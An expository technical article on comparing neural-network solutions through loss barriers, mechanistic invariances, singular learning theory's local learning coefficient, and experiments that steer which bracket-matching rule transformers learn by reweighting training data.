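The figure of 0.53 applies to the weights as written. Rescaling the ReLU units would change it but can't bring it below ¼. A has one negative outgoing weight and B has none, and rescaling can't change these signs, so the negative weight must pass through zero on any path from A to B. At that point, only one hidden unit affects the output.

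One ReLU unit can't get a mean squared error below ¼ on XOR. If its output isn't positive on both (0,1) and (1,0), one of those inputs contributes a squared error of at least 1, so the mean is at least ¼. Otherwise, let s be the sum of those two outputs. The unit's input before the ReLU is a linear function of a and b plus a constant, so its values at (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sum as its values at (0,1) and (1,0). The outputs at (0,0) and (1,1), which should both be 0, therefore add up to at least s. The four squared errors then total at least 2(1 − s/2)² + 2(s/2)² = 1 + (1 − s)², which is never less than 1.

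This argument also applies to curved paths. Among networks with two hidden units and no constant at the output, no low-loss path joins A to B, whatever the alignment. The path we found earlier needed the two extra units.

### Mechanistic similarity as shared invariances

For larger networks, we need an independent way to tell whether two solutions differ before we can test whether barriers indicate a difference. Lubana and colleagues compare the input properties each network relies on. They assume that independent factors, such as an object's shape and its background, generate each example. To intervene on a factor, they set it to a random value while leaving the other factors and the correct label unchanged. A network is invariant to the intervention if its loss doesn't rise. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same interventions.

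Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two solutions can't be linearly connected, even after alignment, they must be mechanistically dissimilar. In support, they offer a theorem about ReLU networks with one hidden layer and equal, fixed outgoing weights. According to the theorem, if two such networks rely on properties of different complexity, no permutation makes them linearly connected. Complexity here is roughly the number of thresholds needed to read the label from the property.

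The main step of the proof uses the fact that each unit's total input changes at a constant rate as we move along the line. A graph of the unit's output against t is therefore straight while the unit stays on or stays off, and bends upward where it switches. If the loss stays at zero, these outputs must add up to a constant, which is possible only if none of the graphs bends. So no unit can switch on or off along the way, and matched units must be active on the same training inputs. Networks with different thresholds can't satisfy this condition.

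However, the theorem shows that certain differences cause a barrier, whereas the conjecture holds that a barrier implies a difference. Taken literally, the conjecture fails for the XOR networks. If we randomise either a or b and keep the original label, A and B are each wrong half the time. Neither network is invariant to either intervention, so the definition counts them as similar, yet every path between them has a barrier. The conjecture is about much larger networks trained by gradient descent, and the example doesn't settle whether it holds for them. It does show that two networks can rely on the same inputs and still process them differently.

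### Experiments with spurious cues

Lubana and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers by adding a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, in a position that gave away the correct class. Networks trained with the box learned to rely on it, while networks trained without it relied on the photograph. The researchers could join the two kinds of network with a curve of low loss on images with the box, but not with a straight line, even after permutation. Networks at different points along the curve responded differently when the researchers moved the box or replaced the photograph.

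They also took networks trained on data in which some images had the box, then fine-tuned them (continued training them) on 2,500 images without it. The table gives test accuracy for networks whose original training data had the box in 60% of images. "Barrier-based" is their own method. It adds one term that raises the loss on the line back to the original network and another that makes the network represent images similarly with and without the box.

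| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Barrier-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the correct class | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, photograph replaced | 83.4% | 8.75% |

The two networks perform almost equally well on clean images, but the first still relies on the box. In the last row, it predicts the box's class 83.4% of the time, even though the photograph shows something else. The second does so close to 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

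Removing the barrier term on CIFAR-100, with the cue in 70% of training images, raised accuracy with replaced photographs from 21.2% to 88.9%, so the networks went back to following the cue. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose only from 8.6% to 18.6%, which suggests that the other term was mainly responsible for turning those networks away from the cue. Forcing a barrier can therefore push a network towards a different mechanism, though the effect varies by dataset.

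### Text classifiers that generalise differently

Lubana and colleagues built the difference into their training data, but in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found barriers between models that differed only in their seeds. They studied 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, each fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The seed determined the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final classification layer.

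Juneja and colleagues measured the largest barrier on any part of the line between each pair of models, and used these measurements to group the models. The models formed two clusters, with low barriers within each and higher ones between them. They then tested the models on sentence pairs that share all their words but differ in meaning, such as "The judge paid the clerk" and "The clerk paid the judge".

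| | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary test data | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy on pairs with the same words but different meanings | 30.1% | 9.6% |

Models in the smaller cluster behave as if they mostly ignore word order. Those in the larger cluster do better but are still usually wrong on these pairs. Juneja and colleagues also searched for permutations of units within attention heads that would align the models better, and found that the units' original order matched best. We would expect this of models that start from the same pretrained weights, and it makes poor alignment a less likely cause of the barriers.

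A curved path with nearly constant loss on ordinary data connected the two clusters. The loss on the same-word pairs rose to a peak along this path, so some models on it generalised worse than those at either end.

The pattern is weaker elsewhere. On a task about duplicate questions, the two clusters scored 0.436 and 0.424 on a similar diagnostic test. On a grammar task, only one of 48 models stood apart from the rest. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, showed barriers of similar size without clear clusters. The distance between two models' weights also predicted generalisation well, so the barrier may not be the property that matters most.

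Still, in the main experiment, a barrier measured on ordinary data revealed a difference that barely showed up in ordinary accuracy. We can reasonably treat a barrier that remains after a good alignment as evidence that two networks work differently somewhere, but we can't use it to locate the difference. The BERT models probably share many circuits from pretraining, so a barrier between them is weak evidence against any particular circuit appearing in both.

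### When there is no barrier

Two networks can use different algorithms even when there is no barrier between them. The second step of our four-unit path is a straight line. At its start, the outgoing weights are 1, −2, 0 and 0, and the network runs A's algorithm. At its end, they are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and it runs B's. The incoming weights are identical at both ends, and the barrier is exactly zero.

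Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for linear models but expect it to be rare in practice. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) studies a similar effect in pretrained models, where the computations of two models run almost independently inside the merged network. Wider networks have more room for this, so extra width might remove a loss barrier without making the two algorithms more alike.

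Kiss and colleagues also found that in ResNet-20 networks 16 times the standard width, moving a tenth of the way towards an aligned partner raised test accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points. Moving towards an unaligned partner lowered it by 0.07 points, and moving in a random direction made almost no difference. The gain could come from features the two networks share, or from a second computation whose errors partly cancel those of the first.

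Interchange interventions can help separate these cases. In the four-unit example, overwriting the unit that counts the inputs changes the first network's output but not the second's. If overwriting matched units has the same effect in two trained networks, that is much better evidence that the circuit replicates than flat loss along the line between them.

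## Third check: how much of weight space each solution occupies

The first two checks compare networks we have already trained. To judge which of two solutions a new training run is likely to find, we also need to know how easy each one is to reach. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures this by the volume of nearby weight settings that perform almost as well as the solution itself.

### Measuring the volume

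Take a solution w\* and collect all the nearby weights whose loss exceeds L(w\*) by less than a tolerance ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as a power of ε:

vol(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ extra bits to specify weights with half the excess loss, as Wang and Murfet (2026) explain in *Patterning*.

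In the simplest case, the loss rises quadratically in every direction. With d weights, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. Statisticians call such models regular. Neural networks are not regular, since rescaling a ReLU unit, for example, moves the weights along a curve of constant loss. Four loss landscapes with two weights each show how flatness affects λ.

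| Loss near the solution | Low-loss region | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | Disc of radius √ε | 1 |
| w₁² | Strip of width 2√ε | ½ |
| w₁⁴ | Strip of width 2ε^(1/4) | ¼ |
| w₁²w₂² | Cross along both axes, area proportional to √ε log(1/ε) | ½ |

The second and third landscapes have the same set of perfect solutions, the line w₁ = 0, but λ is lower in the third because the loss rises more slowly away from the line. In general, the volume is proportional to ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1). The multiplicity m is 1 in the first three rows, which gives a plain power law, and 2 in the last, which adds a logarithmic factor. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that λ never exceeds d/2 and falls below it because of flat directions.

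### From volume to odds

The theory connects volume with learning through a Bayesian learner. The learner starts with a prior, which is the plausibility of each setting of the weights before any data arrive. It then multiplies the prior by the probability that each setting gives to the training data, and normalises the result to get the posterior. The loss L here is the average of −log(probability of the correct output), measured in nats (natural-log units), so n examples multiply the prior by exp(−nL). Squared error fits this scheme if we assume Gaussian noise in the outputs.

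The posterior mass near a solution is the integral of exp(−nL) times the prior. Weights whose excess loss is far below 1/n keep nearly all of their prior mass, and weights far above 1/n lose nearly all of it. The integral is therefore close to exp(−nL(w\*)) times the volume at tolerance 1/n, which is proportional to n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of this mass is the free energy:

F ≈ nL(w\*) + λ log n

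Watanabe proved this formula, with smaller terms that we leave out here, for losses that a power series describes near every point. The log odds between two solutions follow by subtraction:

log [P(near w₁) / P(near w₂)] ≈ n(L₂ − L₁) + (λ₂ − λ₁) log n

At equal loss, the first term vanishes and the solution with the lower λ is favoured by a factor of n raised to the difference in λ. Watanabe calls this internal model selection. It happens even under a uniform prior, because more low-loss settings lie around the more degenerate solution. *Math for AI safety* gives the expected generalisation error in the Bayesian setting as λ/n, so a solution is "simple" in the relevant sense when its λ is small, however many weights it has.

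### The two XOR networks

Networks A and B each have eight weights, since each unit has two incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight. A regular model of that size would have λ = 4. We can find λ for each network by working out, for each of the four training inputs, what conditions nearby weights must satisfy to keep the loss below ε.

Some inputs require a combination of weights to stay within about √ε of an exact value, and each such input multiplies the volume by √ε. Others only require a unit to stay off. A sizeable share of nearby weight settings keeps the unit off with no error, so these inputs don't affect the exponent of ε.

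| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) → 0 | Both units off: free | Both units off: free |
| (0,1) → 1 | Output must equal 1: one constraint | Second unit must contribute 1: one constraint |
| (1,0) → 1 | Output must equal 1: one constraint | First unit must contribute 1: one constraint |
| (1,1) → 0 | The two units must cancel: one constraint | Both units off: free |
| Volume | ε^(3/2) | ε |
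| λ | 3/2 | 1 |

The difference comes from the input (1,1). Network A outputs zero there by subtracting 2 from 2, so a small change to almost any weight makes the output nonzero. Network B outputs zero because both units are off, and they can stay off under many small changes to the weights.

The posterior therefore favours B by a factor of about n^(1/2), up to a constant. With 1,000 examples drawn from the four cases, this is about 32 to 1 before including the constant. The constant depends on the prior and on how large a neighbourhood we count, and part of it reduces B's advantage. Four quantities must be negative to keep B's units off where they should be, and only about an eighth of small random changes make all four negative. A needs only one negative quantity, which half of such changes produce. These factors don't grow with n, so B's advantage eventually outweighs them.

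Watanabe's proofs don't cover this example, because relu(x) has a corner at zero and no power series describes it there. We applied the volume definition directly instead. The step from a volume of ε^λ to a mass of n^(−λ) follows from the integral and doesn't depend on how smooth the loss is.

### When the losses are only nearly equal

Suppose one solution's loss is 0.001 nats lower than another's, but its λ is higher by 5. The posterior favours the simpler solution, the one with the lower λ, as long as 5 log n exceeds 0.001n, which holds until n reaches about 54,500. With 10,000 examples, it favours the simpler solution by 36 nats, or odds of about e³⁶ to 1, and with 100,000 it favours the lower-loss solution by 42 nats.

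With enough data, any difference in loss outweighs any difference in λ, because n grows much faster than log n. With 10¹² examples, log n is only about 27.6, so a λ gap of 1,000 amounts to about 27,600 nats, and a loss gap of 0.00000003 nats per example would cancel it. Two large language models whose losses match to three decimal places may therefore still be far from equal for this comparison. How much this matters for real training depends on whether loss matters as much in gradient descent as in Bayesian learning, which we discuss below.

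### Estimating λ in a trained network

Nobody can count constraints by hand in a large network, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. The idea is to let the weights wander randomly around the trained solution, with a pull towards low loss, and to see how high the loss typically rises. If the pull weights each setting by exp(−nβL), the excess loss ε follows a distribution proportional to ε^(λ−1) exp(−nβε). Its mean is λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average excess loss by nβ gives λ. The estimator of Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, works this way:

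λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss of the trained network)

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the sampling is weighted toward low loss. An additional term, (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖², keeps the sampler near the trained weights. For the XOR networks with nβ = 1,000, an ideal sampler would give an average loss of about 0.0015 around A and 0.001 around B.

The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It takes gradient steps computed on small batches of data and adds Gaussian noise to each step. Several things can go wrong:

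- **The step size may be wrong.** Steps that are too large throw the sampler out of the low-loss region, and steps that are too small leave most of it unexplored. The right size varies from network to network and from place to place in the same network.
- **The pull towards the trained weights may be wrong.** If γ is too large, the sampler never reaches the flat parts of the region, and the estimate is too low. If it is too small, the sampler can drift to another solution and measure that one instead.
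- **Training may have stopped short of a minimum.** The sampler can then find weights with a lower loss than the starting point, which lowers the estimate and can even make it negative.

Lau and colleagues checked their method on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearities and whose exact λ is known. They tuned the sampler once for each batch of experiments. They also recorded an acceptance probability, which indicates how far the approximate sampler's steps depart from those of an exact one. This probability varied widely between networks that shared settings, and they warn that a low value may mean a poor estimate.

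Beyond such checks, there is little theoretical reason to trust the estimates. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that proofs of SGLD's convergence over a whole landscape assume limits on how fast the gradient grows, which probably don't hold for neural networks. They add that degeneracy, the property we want to measure, can make samplers diverge. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) provides an algorithm that computes λ exactly, but only for models with two parameters. Comparing estimates for two networks with the same architecture and sampler settings is safer than relying heavily on a single estimate, although the same source of bias can still affect the two networks differently.

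### How a program's structure shapes its geometry

In the XOR example, solutions that cancel a signal occupied less volume than solutions that switch a unit off. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) develops this link between internal structure and local geometry for Turing machines, where every step can be worked out. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a tape of symbols, a head that reads one square at a time, and a few internal states. For each combination of symbol and state, a table of rules specifies what to write, which state to enter and where to move. A universal machine can run any other machine by reading its table from a separate description tape.

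Replacing each entry of the table with a probability distribution gives a continuous space. An ordinary machine is a corner of this space, where every entry is certain. Near the corner, each entry i has a small probability wᵢ of giving a particular wrong value when the universal machine reads it. The universal machine draws a new sample each time it reads an entry, so it can get the wrong value once and the right value the next time.

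Let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways in which a single misreading of type i makes the answer to input x wrong. For small error probabilities, the chance of a wrong answer on x is approximately Σ gᵢ(x)wᵢ. Murfet and Troiani study the average squared chance of a wrong answer, which is therefore approximately

H ≈ Σᵢⱼ average[gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x)] wᵢwⱼ

After some smoothing, the usual log loss stays within constant factors of H near a correct machine, so the two give the same λ. By the formula, the curvature of H shows which parts of the program matter on the same inputs. If a machine first sorts its inputs into two kinds and handles each with separate rules, an error in one set of rules never affects the other kind of input. The product gᵢgⱼ is then zero whenever i and j belong to different sets of rules, so the branch appears as a block of zeros in the matrix of curvatures.

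Error correction has a different effect. If a machine gives the right answer despite any C errors of the allowed kinds, the chance of a wrong answer involves at least C + 1 error probabilities multiplied together. H then rises only as the power 2(C + 1), and Murfet and Troiani prove that

λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1))

where d is the number of allowed errors. A machine that corrects one error therefore has at most half the regular value of λ. The bound applies only when the noise is limited to the allowed errors. If every entry can go wrong, an error in the final step can change the answer with no time left to correct it.

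Their fullest example is a machine called detectA, which accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. It moves right past Bs in a "reject" state, and when it finds an A it switches to "accept" and stops moving. They run it for two steps on the six strings of length one or two. The table allows 30 kinds of error, of which 24 never spoil an answer on their own. The other six are:

| Misreading | Inputs it can spoil (number of ways) |
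|---|---|
| Accepts after reading a blank | B (1) |
| Fails to accept after reading an A | BA (1) |
| Goes back to "reject" after reading an A in the "accept" state | A, AB, AA (1 each) |
| Accepts after reading a B | B (1), BA (1), BB (2) |
| Stays put after a B | BA (2) |
| Moves left after a B | BA (1) |

The third error is the only one that affects strings starting with A, so it contributes a curved direction of its own. The other five affect only three inputs, B, BA and BB, so they contribute at most three more independent directions. The loss of detectA is therefore curved in only four of its 30 directions. Two of the remaining flat directions involve trade-offs between errors that all cause mistakes on BA. A machine can't move along these two, because that would require a negative error probability.

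These results show exactly how a program's structure can affect its posterior probability, even when another program gives the same answers. They don't carry over directly to trained networks. Murfet and Troiani offer that extension as a hypothesis and acknowledge that the geometry depends on how one introduces errors. For example, if a universal machine skipped part of a program by looking up the answers in a built-in table, the geometry would not reflect any of the structure in that part. Similarly, the same algorithm can have different values of λ in different architectures, so we should compare values of λ only within one architecture and on the same data.

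### One number can't identify an algorithm

Even then, solutions with equal λ can use different mechanisms. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) used posterior sampling to search for programs that solve the detectA task. The search led to a second machine, which erases what it reads and moves left once it has found an A. Murfet and Troiani compared the two machines while allowing only one kind of error, the failure to accept after reading an A, and both have λ = ½. This match means little on its own, because any single direction with ordinary curvature gives that value.

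XOR provides a fuller example, with all eight weights free to vary:

Network D: relu(2 − a − b) − 2 relu(1 − a − b)

Network D mirrors A by counting the inputs that are off and cancelling the count when it reaches two. Replacing a with 1 − a and b with 1 − b turns one network into the other and leaves the XOR task unchanged, so D also has λ = 3/2. The two networks even agree at every point of the unit square. But if we run each on (0,0) and overwrite its first unit with the value that unit takes on (1,1), A outputs 2 and D outputs −2. Neither λ nor the description "count, then cancel" distinguishes the two networks, but a description that specifies what they count does.

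The opposite mistake is to treat a difference in λ as proof of different algorithms. Consider two hidden tanh units without biases that together compute tanh(x):

- tanh(x) + 0 × tanh(2x), where the second unit is idle
- ½ tanh(x) + ½ tanh(x), where the two units share the work

Both networks have the same core computation in Farrugia-Roberts's sense, a single unit that computes tanh(x). In the first network, three combinations of weights affect the output to first order, and each contributes ½ to λ, so λ = 3/2. In the second, only two do. The third combination, the difference between the two incoming weights, changes the output in proportion to its square, so the loss rises as the fourth power of that difference. This combination therefore contributes ¼ instead of ½, and λ = 5/4.

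Reordering or rescaling units, as in our first check, changes low-loss volumes only by a constant factor, so it leaves λ unchanged. If two networks with the same architecture and data have clearly different values of λ, they are therefore not copies related by these symmetries. We still have to examine their internals to learn whether they run different algorithms.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling

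The main objection to using λ for prediction is that these odds describe a Bayesian learner, whereas researchers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD starts from one random setting of the weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples. It never compares the volumes of different solutions. *Math for AI safety* describes the theory as exact for Bayesian learning but not directly for SGD, and Wang and Murfet call the correspondence between the two a hypothesis.

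The usual argument for a connection is that small batches make the gradient noisy. Langevin dynamics, a process that combines downhill steps with suitable noise, samples from the posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would approximate such a process if its noise were equally strong in every direction and at every setting of the weights. The strength of the noise would set the temperature of the process. At a higher temperature, differences in loss matter less, as if n were smaller.

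Real gradient noise isn't so uniform, and our XOR networks are an extreme case. Both fit all four examples exactly, so every example's gradient is zero and SGD stops moving. A Langevin sampler would keep moving through the low-loss region.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) provide the broadest experimental support in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment on two-class problems, usually stopping as soon as a network classified every training example correctly. They then recorded how each network labelled a test set, treated each distinct labelling as a function, and counted how often SGD found it. They estimated each function's Bayesian probability using Gaussian processes, which describe very wide networks with random weights.

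The two probabilities correlated well across several architectures and datasets, and for variants of SGD such as Adam. The Bayesian probabilities of functions that fit the training data can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found the tiny fraction with high probability. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from how weights map to functions, and less from the choice of optimiser.

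The experiment counts two networks as the same function if they label the test set alike, whatever they do internally, so it would not distinguish networks A and D on any test set from the unit square. The agreement also leaves room for smaller differences that depend on settings such as batch size, and a preference of 32 to 1 is small on a scale of hundreds of orders of magnitude. The results make it plausible that volume affects which solutions SGD finds, but they don't test whether λ predicts the choice between two algorithms. Wang and Murfet's experiment with bracket strings, described in the next section, tests this more directly.

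There is also a theoretical reason why noisy descent might favour low λ. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies how noise moves the weights once the loss is close to zero. The family of losses he uses as an illustration includes x⁴y², which is zero on both axes. Away from the origin, λ is ½ on the horizontal axis and ¼ on the vertical one. If the weights start on the horizontal axis, noise keeps pushing y away from zero, and the resulting loss is smaller where x is small, because the valley is wider there. On average, this pulls the weights towards the origin with strength 2/x. When they reach it, they become trapped on the vertical axis, where λ is lower.

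Larsson derives a similar pattern for a wide class of losses, with the weights moving through regions of lower and lower λ as far as zero-loss paths allow. The result assumes equal noise in all directions and a loss that a power series can describe, which excludes ReLU networks. He also does not fully prove that the process converges to the limit he describes. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) instead model late training as diffusion through a porous material. They argue that with reasonable settings, SGD's local distribution, if it settles, is close to a posterior at some temperature, adjusted for which regions the weights can reach. They report supporting experiments on several models and datasets.

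Other work shows that SGD's noise has its own effects. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of continuous symmetries, the noise pushes the weights steadily along the flat direction towards a particular point. All points along that direction fit the data equally well, so a posterior with a flat prior would spread over all of them. *What is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues) finds that the time SGD spends in each region follows a formula like the one for physical systems at a fixed temperature. The "energy" in this formula depends on the noise as well as the loss, so SGD can spend very different amounts of time near two solutions with equal loss, for reasons unrelated to λ. Some effects of the noise still favour simplicity, and *Stochastic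 Collapse* (2023) shows that it can draw a network towards simpler subnetworks, such as ones where some units have become redundant.

SGD may also end up in degenerate regions because they are hard to leave. If the loss is w², the gradient at w = 0.1 is 0.2, but if the loss is w⁴, it is 0.004. In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (2024), Corlouer investigates this trapping in small artificial landscapes, along with the hypothesis that SGD's end points follow a low-temperature posterior. Trapping and volume both favour degenerate solutions, but their predictions can differ. A Bayesian learner takes every solution into account, including distant ones, whereas SGD can get stuck at the first degenerate solution it reaches. If training usually reaches a moderately degenerate solution early on, runs from many seeds may end there even though a more degenerate solution exists elsewhere.

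The posterior can also match the order in which solutions appear during training. Chen, Lau and colleagues studied this in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), with a very small network that must represent more features than it has hidden dimensions. In one version with six features and two dimensions, every sudden change they observed in training lowered the loss and raised λ. The free energy formula predicts that a Bayesian learner will change in the same direction as n grows, because more data make accuracy matter more relative to simplicity. However, we would also expect this pattern if training simply learned easy structure first, so the agreement is fairly weak evidence that SGD follows the posterior.

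If training can reach two solutions with equal loss, it's reasonable to expect the one with a much lower λ more often. But we can't assume that the actual ratio between seeds will be n^(gap in λ). In the XOR example, we found that every path from A to B with only two hidden units crosses a region where the loss is at least ¼. SGD is unlikely to climb out of A once it has settled there, so how often each network appears depends on how many starting points lead to it. We can't work that out from the volume of weights near each minimum, but we could estimate it by training the two-unit network from a few thousand seeds and counting how many runs end at each solution.

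## An experiment in which the data shift the choice between two algorithms

If the low-loss volume around a solution affects how often training finds it, changing that volume should change how often the solution appears. Wang and Murfet tested this with networks that check brackets, a task where two rules fit the training data perfectly.

### Two rules for brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 round brackets. Two possible rules depend on a string's height, which starts at zero, rises by one for each opening bracket and falls by one for each closing bracket. The equal-count rule accepts a string if its height ends at zero. The nesting rule also requires that the height never fall below zero, so that every closing bracket has an earlier opening bracket to match.

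The training set had 200,000 different strings. Half satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a network could label all of them correctly with either rule. Li and colleagues used 1,000 strings that satisfy only the equal-count rule as an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, meaning a test on inputs of a kind the training data did not contain.

| String | Height after each bracket | Equal-count | Nesting | Used for |
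|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 | Accept | Accept | Training |
| `(())))` | 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 | Reject | Reject | Training |
| `))((` | −1, −2, −1, 0 | Accept | Reject | OOD test |
| `())(()` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | Accept | Reject | OOD test |

OOD accuracy is the share of these test strings that a network rejects. It is 100% for a network that follows the nesting rule exactly and 0% for one that follows the equal-count rule.

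### How often each rule appears

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers with one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. They used three strengths of weight decay (a training term that shrinks the weights), five sets of initial weights and three data orders. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kinds used in training, but out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy varied widely.

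| Layers | Networks | OOD accuracy exactly 0% | In between | OOD accuracy at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 29 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 75 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 72 | 13 |

Weight decay favoured equal-count in networks with one or three layers and nesting in networks with two. The number of heads made no significant difference. In some settings, changing only the initial weights or only the data order moved OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points. LSTMs, an older architecture that reads a string one symbol at a time, all scored above 60%. They also had more parameters than the transformers, so the architecture may not be the only reason for their scores.

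Eighteen of the 30 one-layer networks without weight decay followed a third rule on the OOD strings, accepting any string that starts with an opening bracket. This rule would wrongly accept half of the training strings that should be rejected, so these networks must have used something else on ordinary data. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on strings like those they trained on.

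Two networks can also follow the same rule by different means. In the two- and three-layer networks, Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention separates positions below height zero from the rest. They found two main types:

- **Violation-detecting heads** attend to the positions below zero.
- **Sign-matching heads** attend to those positions only if the string ends below zero, and otherwise attend to the remaining positions.

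When a network had either type of head on ordinary strings, its OOD accuracy was above 50% in 96% of cases. But forcing all heads to attend equally to every earlier position lowered OOD accuracy in networks with violation-detecting heads and raised it in networks with sign-matching heads. Accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average, so the same test on ordinary data would not have revealed the difference. We could therefore correctly predict that a second network will follow the nesting rule and still be wrong about which heads support it.

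### Measuring the effect of one training string

Wang and Murfet wanted to control which rule training finds. Since Bayesian learning favors the solution with the lower LLC when losses are equal, they looked for training strings that would raise one solution's LLC more than the other's.

Suppose we give one string x a little more weight in the training data. The loss changes from L(w) to (1 − h)L(w) + hℓₓ(w), where ℓₓ(w) is the loss on x and h is small. This multiplies the posterior at each setting of the weights by exp(−nβh[ℓₓ(w) − L(w)]), up to normalisation. Probability moves away from weights whose loss on x is higher than their average loss.

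Now consider the average excess loss around a solution w\*, which the LLC estimator multiplies by nβ. Differentiating this average with respect to h and dividing by nβ gives the susceptibility of the solution to x:

χₓ = −Cov[L(w) − L(w\*), ℓₓ(w) − L(w)]

The covariance is over weights sampled near w\*, so one can estimate χₓ without retraining the network. If χₓ is positive, giving x more weight raises the average of the original excess loss. Wang and Murfet interpret this as an increase in the LLC and call such a string "hard" for that solution.

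### From susceptibilities to new training data

Measuring every string at both solutions gives two lists of numbers, χᴺ for nesting and χᴱ for equal-count. To favour nesting, Wang and Murfet ask for a change of −δ in the nesting average and +δ in the equal-count average. Many reweightings would achieve this to first order, and they take the one with the smallest sum of squares:

change in weights = δ[(S_N + C)χᴱ − (S_E + C)χᴺ] / (S_N S_E − C²)

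S_N and S_E are the sums of squares of the two lists, and C is the sum of their products. If S_N = S_E, the expression simplifies to δ(χᴱ − χᴺ)/(S_N − C), so each string's weight changes in proportion to the difference between its two susceptibilities. A string that is harder for equal-count than for nesting gets more weight. Reversing the sign of δ favours equal-count instead.

Wang and Murfet used the gap to identify useful kinds of string, then generated more of them:

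1. They took 30 of Li and colleagues' networks and measured susceptibilities on 1,024 random training strings.
2. They averaged the results over the three networks with the highest OOD accuracy (about 91%) and over the three with the lowest (0% to 11%), then compared the two averages.
3. The strings that were much harder for the nesting networks were often correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as `(())))`. Wang and Murfet call these "almost nested".
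4. At the other extreme, they found strings whose counts differ by two and whose path spends at least as much time below zero as above it, such as `))(())`. They call these "almost equal".

The two example strings have the same brackets in a different order. Choosing the almost-equal strings took some judgement, because correctly nested strings had slightly more extreme gaps but showed no clear pattern.

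Wang and Murfet then built two new training sets by replacing some of the strings that both rules reject. For one, they removed 36,600 of the 100,000 rejected strings and added two copies each of 18,300 almost-nested strings. For the other, they report removing 67,100 and adding four copies each of 19,000 almost-equal strings. Those copies total 76,000, which is more than the number removed, so one of the reported figures may be a misprint. Both rules still label every string in the new sets correctly.

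### Results

Before training new networks, Wang and Murfet estimated the LLC of 15 existing networks on each dataset. They then trained 100 new networks per dataset, using ten seeds and ten data orders.

| Training data | LLC at equal-count solutions | LLC at nesting solutions | Mean OOD accuracy of new networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | Almost no change | Rose substantially | 0.004 |
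| More almost-equal strings | Fell | Fell much more | 0.497 |

As predicted, the almost-nested strings raised the LLC only at nesting solutions, and all 100 new networks learned equal-count. A researcher who had found a nesting circuit in one of the original networks would have some chance of finding it again in another network trained on the original data, but almost none in one trained on the new data.

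The prediction for almost-equal strings was partly wrong. They were expected to raise the LLC at equal-count solutions, but they lowered it everywhere, and most at nesting solutions. This still shifted a Bayesian learner's preference towards nesting, and OOD accuracy rose. The direction of the shift therefore agrees with the measured LLCs, but not with the mechanism Wang and Murfet intended. They suggest the prediction partly failed because susceptibilities describe the effects of very small changes to the data, and these changes were large. Almost-nested strings make up about 0.5% of randomly sampled strings, but made up over a third of the rejected strings in the new set.

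Another possible reason is that the susceptibility tracks the average of the original loss, while the LLC on a new dataset depends on the new loss. For example, in a network with one weight w and loss aw²/2, adding examples that make the loss steeper keeps the sampled weights closer to zero, so the average of the old loss falls. The estimated LLC on the new data doesn't fall, and it rises if the sampler also pulls towards the trained weight. A string's susceptibility can therefore have the opposite sign to its effect on the estimated LLC, even for a tiny change to the data.

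### Did the LLC really change?

If both solutions have exactly zero loss on every training string, as Wang and Murfet assume, changing how often each kind of string appears can't change the exact LLC. For example, if every string becomes between half and 100 times as common as before, the new loss near a solution lies between half and 100 times the old loss. This changes the low-loss volume by at most a constant factor and leaves the exponent λ the same.

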